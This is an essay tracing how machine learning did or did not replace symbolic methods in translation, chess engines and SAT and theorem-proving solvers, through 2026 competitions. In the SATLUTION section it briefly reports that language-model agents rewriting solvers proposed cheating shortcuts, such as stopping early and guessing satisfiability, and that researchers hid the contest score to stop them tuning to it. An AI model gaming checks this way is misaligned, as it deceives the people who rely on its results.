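In September 2014, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le translated English into French with neural networks alone (*Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*). One network reads the English sentence word by word and condenses it into a list of 8,000 numbers. A second network starts from that list and writes the French sentence, at each step giving a probability to every word in its vocabulary. They trained the system on 12 million pairs of sentences for about ten days. Feeding in the English words in reverse order raised the translation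 score substantially, from 25.9 to 30.6, probably because it put the beginnings of the two sentences close together.

A single network of this kind still scored below the phrase-based baseline, but five combined scored 34.8 and beat it. Sutskever and colleagues called this the first time a purely neural system had beaten a phrase-based baseline by a sizeable margin on a large translation task. The strongest statistical system, which was the best entry in the 2014 contest, still scored higher, at 37.0.

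Small differences in BLEU scores between papers are also unreliable. The contest's website gave the best entry 35.8, but the scoring program that Sutskever and colleagues used gave the same translations 37.0. That 1.2-point gap is nearly as large as the networks' 1.5-point lead over the baseline. The discrepancy doesn't affect the lead, because Sutskever and colleagues scored both systems in the same way.

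Sutskever and colleagues also used their networks to choose among the baseline's 1,000 best candidates for each sentence, a combination that resembles a hybrid except that both parts were learned. This raised the baseline's score from 33.3 to 36.5. A perfect choice would have scored about 45, so the statistical system often produced much better translations than the ones it selected, and the networks recovered about a quarter of the difference.

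Names and rare words were a serious weakness. The networks had a vocabulary of only 80,000 French words and used a placeholder for any word outside it. When a test sentence mentioned Ulrich Hackenberg, a member of Audi's board, the French version kept "Ulrich" and replaced the surname with the placeholder.

Another weakness was that long and short sentences had to fit into a list of numbers of the same length. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this limited the method's performance. Before producing each word, their network went back to the source sentence and gave more weight to the parts most relevant to that word, a technique now called attention. They reported performance comparable to the best phrase-based system. However, Sutskever and colleagues list Bahdanau and colleagues' result on the full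 test as 28.45, almost five points below the baseline. Words outside the network's vocabulary probably account for much of the gap.

At the end of 2014, neural translation was promising, but statistical systems still produced the best translations.

### The view from computational linguistics

In *Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning* (2015), the Stanford language researcher Christopher Manning wrote that deep learning had been lapping at computational linguistics for several years and that 2015 was when "the full force of the tsunami" hit the field's main conferences. At a workshop that summer, the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence had compared language processing to a rabbit in the headlights of deep learning, waiting to be flattened.

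Manning did not think the results justified panic. Deep learning had cut errors in speech and image recognition by a quarter or a half at a time, and Google had just announced 49% fewer errors in its voicemail transcripts. Gains on higher-level language problems had been more modest. He thought they could easily stay modest, because dramatic gains might be possible only on raw signals such as sound and images.

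In his view, most of the progress so far had come from word vectors rather than deep networks. Word vectors are lists of numbers that place words with similar meanings close together, and researchers could add them to an existing system. He contrasted them with n-gram models, which count short sequences of words. Longer sequences are so rare that the counts become useless, and he wrote that this approach now seemed "conceptually bankrupt". N-gram models are statistical, so the technique that looked most obsolete to a leading computational linguist in 2015 was a product of machine learning.

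Manning picked out neural translation as an early sign of what deep systems could do. Within a year, Google reported an improvement in translation as large as the ones he had described in speech and vision. Calling his forecast wrong would be unfair, because he had left room for that possibility. But his article shows that a well-informed expert, writing while the change was under way, could reasonably expect it to be much smaller than it was.

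### Google's neural system

Wu and colleagues explain that neural translation was still hard to use in 2016 because the networks were slow to train and run, handled rare words badly, and sometimes left part of a sentence untranslated. In practice, they had also been less accurate than phrase-based systems, especially with very large training sets.

Google's new system addressed each of these problems. It used 16 network layers, with attention between the reading and writing halves, and special chips made it faster. It also split words into pieces, so that "feud" became "fe" and "ud". It could therefore assemble a name it had never seen, which removed the need for Ulrich's placeholder.

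| System | Year | BLEU, English to French |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based baseline | 2014 | 33.3 |
| Baseline with a network scoring phrase pairs | 2014 | 34.5 |
| Sutskever and colleagues, five networks | 2014 | 34.8 |
| Baseline with networks choosing among its candidates | 2014 | 36.5 |
| Best entry in the WMT contest | 2014 | 37.0 |
| Google, single network before extra training | 2016 | 38.95 |
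| Google, several networks combined after extra training | 2016 | 41.16 |

The progress is clearer in the single networks than in the combined ones. In two years the score for one network rose from 30.6 to 38.95, even before Google's extra training. English to German was harder. Google's single network scored 24.17 on it, 3.4 points better than an earlier competitive system.

Google also asked people to compare its neural system with the phrase-based system it was then using. On average, the neural system made 60% fewer errors when translating between English and French, Spanish and Chinese. This is stronger evidence than BLEU scores, because when Wu and colleagues added a round of training to raise BLEU directly, human judges did not find the translations any better. The 60% figure still has limits, since the judges saw isolated, simple sentences and Google was testing its own product. But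 Google had good reason to get the answer right, because it would rely on the new system, which it launched that year.

The start of the three-year period depends on what counts as a clear win. Sutskever and colleagues beat a baseline in 2014, but Wu and colleagues suggest that the first success against phrase-based translation was a neural system published in 2015, which beat a state-of-the-art phrase-based system by 0.5 BLEU. One of the world's largest translation services switched to neural translation within about two years of either date, so this change was also abrupt by the standard used for ImageNet.

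Part of the neural translator is still hand-written. A short search procedure keeps several unfinished translations, extends each by one word, and drops the least probable. Google added two formulas to it, one to stop the search from favouring short translations and one to make it favour translations that cover the whole source sentence. Translation quality depended mostly on the learned probabilities, and the search helped only a little. When Sutskever and colleagues kept just one unfinished translation at a time instead of twelve, the score of their five networks fell from 34.8 to 33.0.

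### The precedent for theorem proving

Tegmark and Omohundro's examples of machine learning's successes include translation but not image recognition, the field most people would think of first for a revolution in the early 2010s. If they had these two fields in mind, they were right about the date and speed of the change but wrong that GOFAI had dominated both fields. Google had stopped using a rule-based translator as its main system years before 2014, and the programs that AlexNet beat had also learned to classify pictures from labelled examples.

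The established theorem provers are symbolic, so their closest precedent in these two fields is the slow change from SYSTRAN's rules to statistics, rather than the fast one from statistics to neural networks. But this single case from the 1990s is weak evidence about the 2020s, because computers were far less powerful then, much less bilingual text was available, and IBM's statistical methods were weaker than today's neural networks. It would be a mistake to assume that a similar change in theorem proving would also take fifteen years.

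The fields that changed quickly also had large sets of examples, common tests and agreed scores that their statistical systems had already needed, an advantage that a symbolic field may lack. Neural networks could use all of these unchanged. Sutskever and colleagues chose the English-to-French task because the training sentences, the test and the statistical system's 1,000 candidate translations per sentence were publicly available. They could swap one learned method for another and compare the scores directly. SYSTRAN's grammars and dictionaries would have given them much less to train on.

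## Chess programs

Chess is a more direct test of the claim about 2014 than images or translation, because the best chess programs that year were still symbolic. They searched through moves and replies and judged positions with a formula that people had written. IBM's Deep Blue used this design to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and programs of the same type kept improving for the next two decades.

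Chess programs play each other thousands of times, so Elo ratings can date the change closely. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, its expected share of the points is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a draw counts as half a point. A lead of 100 points predicts a score of 64%, and a lead of 400 points predicts 91%.

### How a classical program chooses a move

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes the classical design used in Stockfish, a free, volunteer-developed program. Stockfish had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC).

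Its formula added up weighted features of the position, such as each side's pieces, their freedom to move, the pawn structure and the safety of the king. In an invented example, White has an extra pawn (+1.0) and a pair of bishops (+0.4) but an exposed king (−0.6), so the position scores +0.8, a little less than a pawn in White's favour. The developers set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning, so even this formula had a small learned element.

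Such a formula is unreliable in the middle of an exchange. If White has just taken a pawn and Black is about to take White's queen, counting the pieces gives the wrong answer. Stockfish therefore played out such captures before applying the formula.

The search looks for White's best move on the assumption that Black will choose the reply worst for White. Suppose White has three moves, and Black has three replies to each.

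| White's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| B | −1.0 | skipped | skipped | at most −1.0 |
| C | +0.8 | +0.2 | skipped | at most +0.2 |

Black would answer A with the second reply, so A is worth +0.3. The first reply to B already gives −1.0. Black's other replies could only make B worse for White, so the program drops B without scoring them. It drops C after two replies for the same reason. This method, called alpha-beta search, scores six positions here instead of nine and is certain to pick the same move as a full search.

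The savings grow quickly with depth if the program tries good moves first. If every position had 30 legal moves, looking two moves ahead for each side would mean scoring 30^4, or 810,000, positions. Alpha-beta with perfect ordering would score only 30^2 + 30^2 − 1, or 1,799. It saves nothing with the worst ordering, so programmers put a lot of effort into rules for guessing which move to try first.

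Stockfish also uses shortcuts that can go wrong. One assumes that passing would be worse than making a move. If a player could pass and still stand so well that the opponent would never have allowed the position, the program stops searching that branch. The assumption fails in the rare positions where every move would leave the player worse off than passing.

### AlphaZero against Stockfish

DeepMind's AlphaZero replaced the formula with a deep network. The network takes a position and returns a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the result, from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then follows one line of play at a time. It gives priority to moves with a high probability from the network, moves that have led to good positions, and moves it has rarely tried.

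AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, without human games or advice, and trained by playing against itself, at first randomly. Training adjusted the network so that its estimates of the games' results came closer to the actual results, and its move probabilities came closer to the choices the search had made. The improved network then made later searches better. Tegmark and Omohundro treat this success as a precedent for searching for proofs, and DeepMind later adapted the training idea to mathematics in AlphaProof.

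AlphaZero is a hybrid because its search procedure was hand-written. It replaced alpha-beta with another kind of search.

In the first match against Stockfish, which Silver and colleagues reported in December 2017, AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games, drew 72 and lost none. That is a score of 64%, or a lead of about 100 Elo points. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish.

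The match conditions were open to objection. Both programs had exactly one minute for each move, so Stockfish could not save time for difficult positions. It ran 64 threads but had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already examined. The version used was the 2016 champion, which Stockfish's developers had had a year to improve. The paper was also a preprint, and VentureBeat noted that DeepMind's claims had not yet been peer reviewed.

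A year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues answered most of these points in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, published in *Science*. They ran 1,000 games with three hours per game and 15 extra seconds per move, and gave Stockfish 44 processor cores, as in the TCEC. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. It also won matches against a January 2018 version of Stockfish and against one with a strong library of prepared openings, and it beat Stockfish when given only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

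AlphaZero won again, but by a smaller margin. It scored 57%, with 839 draws, which corresponds to a lead of about 52 rating points, roughly half the earlier one. Longer games between strong programs tend to produce more draws, which may account for part of the difference. The comparison is still open to objection because AlphaZero ran on four of Google's specialised chips and Stockfish on ordinary processors, and there is no exact way to equalise the two.

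The games also suggested a weakness in the classical program. Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster who analysed thousands of them, says in DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaZero* (2018), that traditional engines make few obvious mistakes but "can drift" in positions that calculation cannot settle. In those positions, a program depends on its evaluation.

### A small network inside Stockfish

Stockfish kept its hand-written formula for almost three years after losing to AlphaZero. According to its release notes, Stockfish 11, released in early 2020, was 150 Elo points stronger than the version that had lost. That is more than AlphaZero's lead in either match, although gains against older versions of the same program may not carry over fully to other opponents.

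Public competitions from that year suggest that Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program volunteers had built on AlphaZero's principles, were closely matched. Leela won TCEC Season 17, and Doggers (2020), in *Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship*, reports another narrow victory. Stockfish then won the TCEC rematch 53.5 to 46.5, according to *The TCEC18 Computer Chess Superfinal*.

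In August 2020 the Stockfish developers added a neural network. They took the design, called NNUE for "efficiently updatable neural network", from programs that play shogi, or Japanese chess. The network had to be fast because alpha-beta search scores tens of millions of positions a second, and a network as large as AlphaZero's would have slowed the search drastically.

NNUE saves time because a move changes very little on the board. In a simplified version, training attaches a list of numbers to each fact of the form "there is a white knight on g1". The network's first layer adds up the lists for all the facts that are true of the position. *noru 1.0.3*, the documentation of a software library for such networks, gives the formula as a fixed starting value plus this sum. With all 32 pieces on the board, the sum has 32 lists. When the knight moves from g1 to f3, the program does not start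 again. It calculates

new sum = old sum − list for "knight on g1" + list for "knight on f3".

A capture needs one more subtraction. The later layers are small enough to calculate afresh each time.

The network was still slower than the formula. *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* reports that using the network cut the number of positions examined per second from about 100 million to 50 million. Its more accurate evaluations far outweighed the lost speed. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a gain of 92.8 Elo points over 60,000 fast games on one thread, and 89.5 points over 40,000 somewhat longer games on eight threads, with a margin of error of about two points for each.

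According to the notes for Stockfish 14, the program had gained about 80 points a year since 2016, so the network brought a little more than a year's progress at once. This modest gain was enough to make the developers change their method.

The symbolic version of Stockfish supplied the training data for the first networks that replaced part of it. It searched millions of positions to a moderate depth and scored each one with its hand-written formula, and the networks learned from those scores.

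Stockfish's developers removed the formula in stages. Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, used the network by default but kept the formula. For a time, according to *Stockfish NNUE*, the program used the network only when the two sides had fairly equal material, and the faster formula otherwise. The developers deleted the formula from their working version on 11 July 2023 because it had become unimportant to the program's strength but took up roughly a quarter of the code, according to their explanation in *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux, compiled by Joost VandeVondele* (2023). *SF wiki exploration* quotes Stockfish documentation that puts the formula about 250 points below the network by then. The first official release without the formula was Stockfish 16.1, in February 2024.

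### Chess without search

A network that judges positions well enough might make search unnecessary. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of this idea at DeepMind. The researchers took 10 million games between people and used Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. Producing these 15 billion estimates would have taken one computer about 24 years. They then trained a network with 270 million adjustable numbers to predict the estimates. To play, the program uses the network to evaluate each legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

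The chess program built by Ruoss and colleagues reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. They suggest that the two groups' ratings may be hard to compare, and that programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do.

Their tournament between programs shows how much searching still adds.

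| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | 2299 | not tested |
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16, 0.05 seconds for each legal move | not tested | 2711 |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds for each position | not tested | 2935 |

Even a brief search added between 440 and 480 Elo points to the strength of AlphaZero and Leela. Ruoss and colleagues' network was rated 412 points below the version of Stockfish used to train it, so it would be expected to score about 9% against that version. Ruoss and colleagues could not say whether a larger network would close the gap.

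The network also had trouble finishing games it had already won. If several moves all looked certain to win, it might switch plans from one move to the next and never deliver checkmate. For the online games, Ruoss and colleagues had the program, which otherwise played without search, consult Stockfish's search when the five best moves all had a predicted chance of winning above 99%.

Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that the Leela team's design, described in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), plays better than theirs at a similar size and needs less computation. Language models were much weaker at the time. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which had no special training in chess, reached a rating of 1755 against other programs, and GPT-4 struggled to complete a game without an illegal move. Both models are several generations old, so these results are a poor guide to what language models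 can do in 2026.

### What the network replaced

Stockfish was still the leading chess program in 2026. In April it won its 12th TCEC season in a row, as Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports. It beat Reckless 59 to 41, according to the forum thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026). Leela Chess Zero had lost the six previous finals, scoring between 41.5 and 48 points out of 100. Leela sometimes finishes first in other events. Chessdom's *Leela Chess Zero wins TCEC Swiss 7* reports that it finished a point ahead of Stockfish 17 in that shorter event.

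Stockfish, the best program by competition results, added machine learning but kept its symbolic part, alpha-beta search, which people are still improving. The notes for Stockfish 18, from 2026, describe a "heavily refined search" that corrects the network's scores using patterns it finds as it searches, and that can examine over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware. The training data now come from the self-taught line of programs. For Stockfish 19, the latest release, the developers used a Leela network to rescore hundreds of billions of positions.

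The same division holds in the programs people use, since Stockfish runs on ordinary computers and phones. Publications are less informative, because researchers now use chess mainly to test other ideas, according to Ruoss and colleagues, who say they were not trying to build the strongest engine themselves. A count of such papers would suggest that networks had taken over chess entirely. Descriptions of the engines can also mislead. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes Stockfish 17 as using hand-written evaluation functions, which its developers had already removed.

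| Program | Year | Evaluation | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | 1997 | Hand-written | Alpha-beta |
| AlphaZero | 2017 | Large network | Monte Carlo |
| Stockfish 11 | 2020 | Hand-written | Alpha-beta |
| Stockfish 12 | 2020 | Small network and hand-written formula | Alpha-beta |
| Stockfish 16.1 | 2024 | Small networks only | Alpha-beta |

The change in evaluation narrowly met the three-year standard for abruptness. AlphaZero had played its first match by December 2017, and the leading classical program relied on a network by September 2020. That program kept part of its old formula until 2023. Chess in 2014 was arguably "ripe for transformation", as Tegmark and Omohundro said of fields they did not name, but the transformation began three years later and replaced only the part of the program that judges positions.

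## Satisfiability solvers and first-order theorem provers

SAT solvers and first-order theorem provers do most of the automatic logical reasoning that other software relies on. A SAT solver handles formulas made of true/false variables, while a first-order theorem prover handles statements about all objects of some kind, such as every number or every list. Both are close to pure GOFAI, and they do the kind of search that Tegmark and Omohundro expected machine learning to transform. Both also have regular public contests, which a stronger program based on machine learning could have won at any time since 2014.

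### How a SAT solver works

Suppose someone is drawing up a guest list under four rules.

1. If Ann and Carl both come, Dora comes.
2. If Carl comes, Eve comes.
3. Dora and Eve do not both come.
4. Ben or Carl comes.

Each rule is equivalent to a clause, a list of alternatives at least one of which must be true. Rule 1 becomes "not Ann, or not Carl, or Dora". The solver must find a guest list that satisfies every clause or prove that none exists. With five people there are only 32 possible lists, but formulas from industry can have millions of variables.

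Almost all modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL. A University of Freiburg historical comparison of solvers lists GRASP, from 1997, among the first CDCL solvers.

The solver first assumes that Ann comes. Nothing follows from that, so it also assumes that Ben comes. Still nothing follows, so it assumes that Carl comes. Now rule 1 forces Dora to come and rule 2 forces Eve to come. This step is called propagation. Rule 3 forbids Dora and Eve from both coming, so the solver has reached a conflict.

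The solver then works backwards to find the cause. The violated clause is "not Dora, or not Eve". Eve is on the list because of rule 2, so the solver combines the violated clause with rule 2 by resolution, the inference rule from the earlier shop example, and gets "not Dora, or not Carl". Dora is on the list because of rule 1, and a second resolution gives "not Ann, or not Carl". The solver adds this clause to the original four.

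The choice about Ben did not contribute to the conflict, so the solver jumps back past that choice to the point where it had chosen only Ann. The new clause rules out Carl, and rule 4 then forces Ben to come. If the solver next chooses Dora, rule 3 rules out Eve, and Ann, Ben and Dora make a valid list.

The jump matters more in larger formulas. If twenty unrelated choices lay between Ann and Carl, a solver that only changed its latest choice might run into the same conflict about a million times.

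If the formula has no solution, the solver eventually derives a contradiction that doesn't depend on any of its choices. Its learned clauses then form a proof that a separate program can check.

"Learning" here means deduction. The solver deduced the clause about Ann and Carl from the four rules, without fitting anything to data, and it discards the clause when it moves on to another formula. A literature search that counted clause learning as machine learning would wrongly find machine learning in almost every leading SAT solver since the late 1990s.

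SMT solvers add theories such as arithmetic to SAT solving. The SAT part treats "x > 3" and "x < 2" as two true/false variables, and a specialised arithmetic program adds the constraint that they can't both be true.

### Learned guidance for SAT solvers

The best-known attempt to replace the solver is NeuroSAT, which Daniel Selsam and colleagues described in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (2018). They trained a neural network on random formulas with 10 to 40 variables and told it only whether each formula had a solution. On new formulas with 40 variables, it gave the right verdict 85% of the time, and they could read a solution from its internal state for about 70% of the formulas that had one. It could also solve some larger formulas, with up to 200 variables, if it ran for longer. Selsam and colleagues said it could not compete with existing solvers.

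An accuracy of 85% is of little use to programs that call a SAT solver. As *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) points out, a tool that translates its problem into SAT formulas cannot succeed more often than the solver. If the tool needs ten correct verdicts and each has an independent 85% chance of being right, all ten will be right only about 20% of the time. NeuroSAT also gave no checkable proof when it judged that a formula had no solution.

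Machine learning worked better for guiding an existing solver. CDCL leaves several decisions open, including which variable to choose next, and a bad choice slows the solver but can't produce a wrong answer. In 2019 Selsam and Nikolaj Bjørner trained a network to predict which variables were likely to be involved in a contradiction, and periodically used its predictions to adjust which variables a solver tried first. With these adjustments MiniSat, an older solver, solved 10% more of the 2018 contest formulas within the usual time limit.

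Some contest-winning SAT solvers did use a much smaller kind of learning, the "multi-armed bandit", which is a method for repeatedly choosing between options with unknown payoffs. In a SAT solver, the payoff might be how quickly a choice of variable leads to useful conflicts. MapleCOMSPS, which won the main track of the SAT Competition in 2016, ranked variables partly in this way, and programs descended from it won the next three main contests. Kissat_MAB, the 2021 winner, used a bandit to switch between two hand-written rules for choosing variables.

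These bandits count as learned methods because they fit numbers to a reward. But they fit only a few numbers, usually start over on every formula, and leave the deductions to CDCL. They also didn't give solvers a lasting lead. According to the University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals*, a new version of Kissat from the solver's original developers won all three gold medals in the 2024 main track, far ahead of rivals derived from earlier versions. At least two entrants in that contest were bandit variants of Kissat. But contest results can't isolate the bandit's value, because the entrants also differed in other ways.

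### How a first-order prover works

First-order clauses contain variables that stand for any object, so a prover must work out which objects to consider. For example, suppose it has these three clauses.

1. The parent of *x* is older than *x*.
2. If *x* is older than *y*, and *y* is older than *z*, then *x* is older than *z*.
3. Ann's grandparent is not older than Ann.

The third clause is the negation of what the prover is trying to show. The prover combines clauses 2 and 3 by setting *x* to Ann's grandparent and *z* to Ann, and concludes that no *y* is both younger than the grandparent and older than Ann. By clause 1, the grandparent is older than Ann's parent, so the prover sets *y* to the parent and concludes that Ann's parent is not older than Ann. This contradicts clause 1, which completes the proof.

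Clauses 1 and 2 also imply that everyone's great-grandparent is older than they are, and so on for any number of generations. A prover could keep deriving these true but useless clauses forever.

E and Vampire, two of the strongest provers, search by a method called saturation. They keep one set of clauses they have already used and another set waiting to be used. At each step the prover moves one waiting clause, the "given clause", into the used set and combines it with everything there. It simplifies the new clauses, discards the redundant ones, and adds the rest to the waiting set. It repeats this until it derives a contradiction, runs out of waiting clauses or reaches its time limit.

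As in the shop example, the choice of the next clause matters a lot. A typical hand-written rule usually picks the shortest clause but sometimes picks the oldest, so that every clause is eventually picked.

In 1996 William McCune's prover EQP used such rules to show that three equations proposed by Herbert Robbins in the 1930s are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false. Mathematicians had failed to settle the question for about sixty years. The successful search took about eight days and used no machine learning.

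### Learned guidance for E and Vampire

Once a proof is found, the clauses that contributed to it can serve as positive training examples, and the other clauses the prover selected can serve as negative ones. A classifier trained on these examples can rank the waiting clauses in the next search. As in SAT solving, poor guidance only slows the search.

In *Deep Network Guided Proof Search* (2017), Sarah Loos and colleagues used deep networks to guide E on theorems from Mizar, a large library of formal mathematics. Their system proved 7.36% of the theorems that no automatic prover had proved before, which raised the share with an automatic proof from 56% to 59%. The networks ranked clauses much more slowly than E's hand-written rules, so the team used a network to guide the first phase of the search and the rules to guide the rest.

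ENIGMA, a system by Jan Jakubův and Josef Urban from the same year, dealt with the speed problem by using simpler classifiers on hand-designed features of each clause. By 2019 a later version, built on decision trees, had improved E's performance on the Mizar library by 70% within the same running time. That figure comes from comparing one search strategy with and without guidance. In practice provers run many strategies one after another, so a different unguided strategy might have proved some of the extra theorems.

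Martin Suda's *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement* (2025) reports that a neural network helped the prover Vampire solve 20% more problems than the single hand-written strategy the network first learned from. The comparison used a short time limit and counted only problems the network had not seen in training. The network was quick to run and learned from Vampire's own successful searches.

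These gains are large for a mature kind of program, but a library of related theorems suits learning particularly well because their proofs are often similar. The CADE ATP System Competition, or CASC, is a broader test. CASC's *The CADE ATP System Competition* explains that the competition measures how many problems a prover solves with an acceptable solution and how long it takes.

Vampire dominates that contest. In July 2025 it became the first program to win all eight divisions, according to *The Vampire theorem prover dominates all eight categories at the world championship* (2025), an announcement from CIIRC CTU, the Prague institute where Suda leads Vampire's development. A year later it won every theorem-proving category, as FORSYTE's *Vampire & VaLeaDate successfully participated in the CASC competition at FLoC2026* (2026) reports. It is unclear whether the winning versions used neural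 guidance, but Vampire is still a saturation prover either way. Because Suda leads its development, rivalry between camps should not keep a useful network out of it.

### Language models rewrite the solvers

In the newest use of learning, a language model writes or edits the solver's code beforehand, rather than guiding the search while it runs. The finished solver is an ordinary symbolic program and can run without the model.

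Early results were modest. *AutoSAT* used language models to find better heuristics for a solver. The resulting versions beat MiniSat on 12 of 19 sets of formulas, but beat the much stronger Kissat on only 4. *SolSearch* (Sheng and Huang, 2025) improved the score of Z3, a widely used SMT solver, by 11%.

Soon afterwards AE-Kissat-MAB, a solver edited by language models, won the main track of the 2025 SAT Competition. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that it solved 327 of 400 formulas, compared with 321 for the runner-up, a version of Kissat from its original developers. Each of the 26 solvers had 5,000 seconds per formula. The competition ranks solvers by PAR-2 score, the average time per formula, with each unsolved formula counted as twice the time limit.

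Ding, Luo and colleagues explain how they made the winner in *A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers via Population Evolution* (2025). DeepSeek-R1 analysed strategies, ChatGPT-4.5 generated new ones and Claude 3.7 wrote the code. Most of the changes were to one function, which runs the bandit. People wrote the rest of the program over many years.

AE-Kissat-MAB won because it solved more satisfiable formulas than the runner-up, 173 to 163. It solved only 154 unsatisfiable formulas, while the runner-up solved 158 and another solver, CaDiCaL, solved 161. That weakness matters for formal verification, where an unsatisfiable formula usually means that no input can make the program fail.

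A month later, *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) described a more ambitious attempt, SATLUTION, by researchers at the chip company NVIDIA and the University of Maryland. They gave language-model agents the full code of five solvers from the 2024 competition. In each of 70 cycles, one Claude model planned changes and another made them. The new version then had to compile, pass 115 easy tests, and give answers that an external checker accepted on harder formulas. If it passed, 800 computers took about an hour to measure its speed on the 400 formulas from the 2024 competition, and the agents used the results to plan the next cycle.

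The checks were necessary. In an early trial without fixed written rules for the agents, 7 of 20 cycles failed and 8 more made the solver much worse. Some of the agents' ideas amounted to cheating, such as stopping early and guessing that a formula had a solution. Yu and colleagues also hid the PAR-2 score from the agents until after cycle 33, to discourage them from tuning the solver to the contest's scoring.

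The best version solved 347 of the 2025 contest's formulas, which the agents had not seen. AE-Kissat-MAB solved 334 on the same computers, slightly more than in the official contest because the hardware was different. Language models had helped to make the official winner too, although Yu and colleagues present their result as a victory over "human-designed" winners. They also compared three of their best versions with the contest's top two. If they picked those three by their results on the 2025 formulas, part of the lead could be luck.

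SATLUTION does not appear in the official results and seems not to have been tested independently. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) compared their own solvers with several others made by language models but left SATLUTION out, describing it as closed-source. The 13-formula lead therefore comes from SATLUTION's developers' own measurements. The official 2025 result is better evidence that language models can improve a leading solver, although the margin was smaller.

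### Separate prizes in 2026

For 2026 the SAT Competition created separate categories for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers. Under the rules in *Competition Tracks*, such solvers could win prizes only in those categories. The regular prizes therefore don't show whether a solver written by a language model would have beaten the winners.

SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by a Karlsruhe research group that took part, gives the regular results. A combination of Kissat and Satsuma won the main track, solving 276 formulas. Satsuma looks for symmetries, such as guests who are interchangeable under the rules, so that the solver can avoid trying equivalent cases separately. The group's own program, Mallob, won the parallel track with 300 formulas solved; the runner-up solved 282. Mallob simplifies the formula in several rounds, now including Satsuma's, and then runs many copies of Kissat at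 once. Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues (2026), in *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026*, state that nobody had tuned Mallob's code with AI and that no line came from an AI acting on its own.

| Contest | Winner | Result | Learned contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT main track, 2025 | AE-Kissat-MAB | 327 solved | Bandit, rewritten by language models |
| SAT main track, 2026 | Satsuma with Kissat | 276 solved | AI-made solvers could not win this prize |
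| SAT parallel track, 2026 | Mallob | 300 solved | No AI tuning or AI-written code, according to its developers |
| CASC, 2025 | Vampire | All eight divisions | Unclear |
| CASC, 2026 | Vampire | Every theorem-proving category | Unclear |

The fall from 327 to 276 does not mean that solvers got worse, because the formulas change every year.

### A new solver for every kind of problem

Green and colleagues took machine-written solvers further by having agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol write a solver from scratch for each of 189 families of formulas. A family is a set of formulas with the same origin. The agents could practise on 80% of each family, and the researchers tested each solver on the rest.

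One solver recognised formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard. It then showed by counting, rather than searching, that the rules required more rooks than the board had rows for. Such a solver is useless for anything else, but making one took only about 90 minutes and $37 on average.

For each family, Green and colleagues compared the new solver with whichever of the four latest competition winners had done best on the practice formulas. The new solvers' PAR-2 scores were 12 times better on average, or 5 times better after adding the time to check the answers. They beat the older solver in 121 of the 189 families. In one family, the new solver did better before checking time was added but worse after, because it used a quick way to write proofs that took very long to verify.

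Green and colleagues found that the solvers used only known algorithms, which the agents had matched to the structure of each family. More than half of the solvers used CDCL, usually alongside another method.

Green and colleagues also report that a general solver assembled from more than a hundred of their specialist solvers "won the SAT track" in 2026. But they name the combination of Satsuma and Kissat as that year's overall winner, so their solver presumably won a narrower prize, perhaps for satisfiable formulas or in one of the AI categories.

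AI agents have also begun to write and tune SMT solvers. *LLM2SMT* (2026) describes an agent that wrote an SMT solver without any human-written code. It solved nearly as many problems as the established solvers Z3 and cvc5, but only for a single theory, and some of its proofs failed the checker. Six months later, *Vibe-Coded and Tuned* (2026) reported an agent-written solver for linear arithmetic. In the developers' own tests, the solver beat OpenSMT, which won that category at the 2026 SMT contest, but they concede that the agent may have copied code from existing solvers in its training data. In *Agent-Guided Configuration Tuning for SMT Solvers* (2026), agents improved cvc5 on several kinds of problem by adjusting its settings rather than its code.

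### What has learning replaced?

Machine learning has not displaced symbolic search in the contests. No learned method that solves SAT formulas by itself has come close to winning, and by 2026 every known winner still relied on clause learning or saturation. The 2025 SAT Competition could count as the first clear win for solvers that language models help to write. If so, the three years allowed for an abrupt change run until August 2028, and the separate prizes may make it hard to tell which solvers lead.

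Publications suggest that research topics are changing, not that solvers are in decline. Several of the 2026 papers are about language models that write or tune solvers. The Pragmatics of SAT workshop, which is about building and using solvers, also received a record number of submissions that year, according to SAtRes.

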